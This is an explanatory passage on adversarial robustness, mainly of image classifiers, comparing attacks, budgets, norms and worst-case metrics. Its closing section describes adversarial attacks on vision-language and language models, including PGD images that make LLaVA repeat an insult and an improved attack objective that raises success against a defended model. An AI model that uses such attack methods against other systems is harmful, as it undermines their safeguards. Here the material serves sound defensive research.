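Robust accuracy on ImageNet is lower, even at half the perturbation budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests RobustBench models at ε = 4/255 on 1,000 images. A ConvNeXt-S network with 50 million parameters scored 75.0% on clean images and 53.6% under AutoAttack. The comparison leaves out several strong models built on other models' checkpoints, so the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet is probably higher.

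### A new attack with the same budget

"Other attacks" can mean four things, and adversarial training protects against each to a different degree. It protects best against a new algorithm with the same norm and budget, which can lower the measured accuracy only by the amount that the earlier attack overestimated it.

This loss is modest for ordinary PGD training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary PGD training with training that adds a small module to the network to suppress or rescale internal signals that an attack might exploit. The paper introduces one of these modules, A3. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

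| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| With CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| With FPCM | 85.5% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

A3 gains 9.5 points over plain PGD training under 20-step PGD, but only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. CAS and CIFS appear to improve robustness under PGD but slightly reduce it under AutoAttack. FPCM gains less than a point under PGD but 1.9 points under AutoAttack. Resistance to PGD therefore largely carries over to AutoAttack, but a gain under PGD may not. Testing with a different attack is more important when a method changes the network more.

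### A larger budget

The bound on worst-case loss applies only within the perturbation budget used for training, so it doesn't protect the model against slightly larger perturbations. Shaeiri and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks with 200-step PGD. The first was trained at 8/255, and the others started from a network trained that way and continued training at larger budgets.

| Training budget | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
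|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Doubling the test budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cuts the first network's accuracy from 53% to 18%. Accuracy declines gradually rather than dropping straight to zero, so the network's robustness extends a little beyond 8/255. Training at 16/255 nearly doubles accuracy at that budget but lowers accuracy on clean images by 12 points. A developer who is unsure how large real attacks will be can't just choose a very large training budget, since the third network performs poorly on every test set.

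### Another norm

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit different changes, so training against one does not guarantee robustness to the other, though some robustness may carry over. Shaeiri and colleagues' MNIST network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 scored about 60% under an ℓ2 attack of size 5, compared with 30% for a network trained at 0.3.

A developer could train against attacks under both norms, but sometimes no classifier can resist both. In the earlier example, a positive input has one strong cue of 0.5 and 400 weak cues of 0.05, and a negative input has the same values with a minus sign. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, and the ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, is 1.0.

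- An ℓ1 attacker takes a positive input and spends the whole budget on the strong cue, moving it from 0.5 to −0.5. The weak cues stay at 0.05.
- An ℓ∞ attacker takes a negative input and raises each weak cue by 0.1, from −0.05 to 0.05. The strong cue stays at −0.5.

The two perturbed inputs are identical but have different correct labels, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Relying on the strong cue protects against the ℓ∞ attack, and relying on the weak cues protects against the ℓ1 attack. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.8, a linear classifier that gives the strong cue 60 times the weight of each weak cue resists both attacks.

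Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied trade-offs between robustness to different types of attack, both in theory and in experiments. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained and tested networks against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to 7.84. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train against several norms at once, notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks. The robust accuracies they reported might therefore fall under a more thorough test.

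### Changes that no norm describes

A small limit on the perturbation's norm excludes most rotations, colour changes and blur, even when the object stays easy to recognise. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that changes hue and saturation but not brightness, and can lower a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

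A developer can train on one such change, as Raghunathan and colleagues did with rotations. Zimmerli and colleagues tested how far the benefit of such training extends. They laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half the training images and trained three ResNet-50 networks on the resulting set for three epochs. The networks became more robust to patterns with a different structure but not to patterns in new colours, so the gain covered a narrower range of patterns than a person would have guessed.

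More ordinary training data might be a more general remedy, since it contains more variety. To find out, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six kinds of alteration, including geometric patterns, corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. They measured the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified images that an alteration made the model get wrong, and fitted a line to the results:

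$$\text{success rate} = 55.5\% - 3.16\% \times \log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

On this line, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, about 18,000 times as much data, lowers the success rate only from about 36% to 23%. Part of this drop may come from model size, since models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data.

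The choice of data also seemed to matter. DINOv2-G, which was trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did no better.

Six participants averaged over 93% on the geometric patterns at every level of difficulty, so the correct labels clearly survived. But unlike AutoAttack's perturbations, these alterations aren't chosen to target each model's weak points, and an attacker who did target them would probably succeed more often. The study therefore supports the claim that larger models cope better with unusual images, but gives much less support to the claim that they resist a determined attacker.

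### Averages over attacks and the worst attack on each input

When a developer tests a model against several kinds of attack, the average accuracy can hide how vulnerable the model is to an attacker who can use any of them. Suppose a model scores 60% under each of two attacks on the same 100 images, so its average is 60% and each attack fools it on 40 images. If both attacks fool it on the same 40 images, an attacker who can use either one still fools it on 40, and accuracy is 60%. If the two sets of 40 don't overlap, that attacker fools it on 80, and accuracy is 20%.

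For $k$ attacks with accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_k$, accuracy under the worst attack for each input lies between

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i - (k-1)\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_i a_i.$$

If a model's accuracy is 60% under each of three attacks, the share of images it classifies correctly under all three could be zero. The separate accuracies do not determine this share, so the developer has to record which images the model misclassifies under each attack.

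An average also depends on which attacks the developer includes. A model that scores 60% under one attack and 20% under another averages 40%. If the developer adds random noise as a third attack and the model scores 90% on it, the average rises to 57%, although the model is no safer.

MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and measures both average and worst-case performance. According to Talluri's review, the models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where the average had improved. This result depends partly on the attack strengths in the benchmark, since a large enough change to the input will make any useful classifier fail. In a preprint, Talluri also tested leading CIFAR-10 models and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

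### Adapting to attacks discovered later

No developer can list every future attack, so some researchers propose updating the model as new ones appear. In *continual robust training*, which Dai and colleagues presented in 2025, the developer starts with a model trained against one attack and trains it further when another becomes known. Training on the new attack alone could undo the protection against the old one, so the method adds a penalty based on the model's raw scores. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues tested more than 100 combinations of attacks and that the models kept more of their earlier robustness.

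This makes it easier to respond to a new attack, but someone has to notice the attack first, and the model is exposed until then. Talluri also points out that all the attacks in these experiments came from a fixed list. The results don't show how well the method would work against attackers who devise a new attack in response to each update.

### Language and vision-language models

Adversarial training carries over most directly to models that accept images. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture, usually after an encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. An attacker can use PGD on the pixels, just as with a classifier.

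Text has no equivalent of a small change in brightness, because it consists of separate words or word fragments. A developer can perturb the embeddings of these fragments during training, but the perturbation budget is a poor measure of what an attacker can type, because most perturbed embeddings correspond to no text and a reworded request may move the embeddings a long way. Results for text also depend heavily on the attack. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues in which a better attack objective raised the success rate against one defended language model from 2% to 50%. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

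Another possible defence is to have a reasoning model spend more computation on each answer. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced the success rate of many text attacks towards zero, but helped much less against perturbed images. On a set of images that attackers had optimised against Google's Bard models, the attack success rate against OpenAI's o1-v fell only from 46% to 39%.

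McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input, and that adversarial training makes this more likely. They compared three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The original had no adversarial training. FARE replaces its image encoder with one trained, without labels, so that perturbing an image barely changes its embeddings. Delta2 uses adversarial training both to build the encoder and to teach the model to follow instructions. On attacked images from VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures, the original scored 0%, FARE 23% and Delta2 61%.

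McDonald and colleagues used a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 to try to make each model repeat an insult written in the image. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the model is further from producing the insult. For Delta2, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. For FARE, it made almost no difference (7.0 and 7.2), and against the original LLaVA, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the loss is a less direct measure than the rate of successful attacks. Delta2 also differs from FARE in several ways besides its robustness, including a larger training budget.

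The attacks on Delta2 resembled those that fooled people on CIFAR-10. To make Delta2 call a football a cube, a PGD attack had to make the ball look like a cube. The original LLaVA gave the wrong answer after a change that looked like noise.

McDonald and colleagues also used an adversarially trained image encoder in InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with a 20-billion-parameter language model. Longer reasoning had added little robustness on the images optimised against Bard, but it added significantly more with the new encoder. Those images are a fixed test set perturbed using other models, so this gain measures resistance only to transfer attacks.
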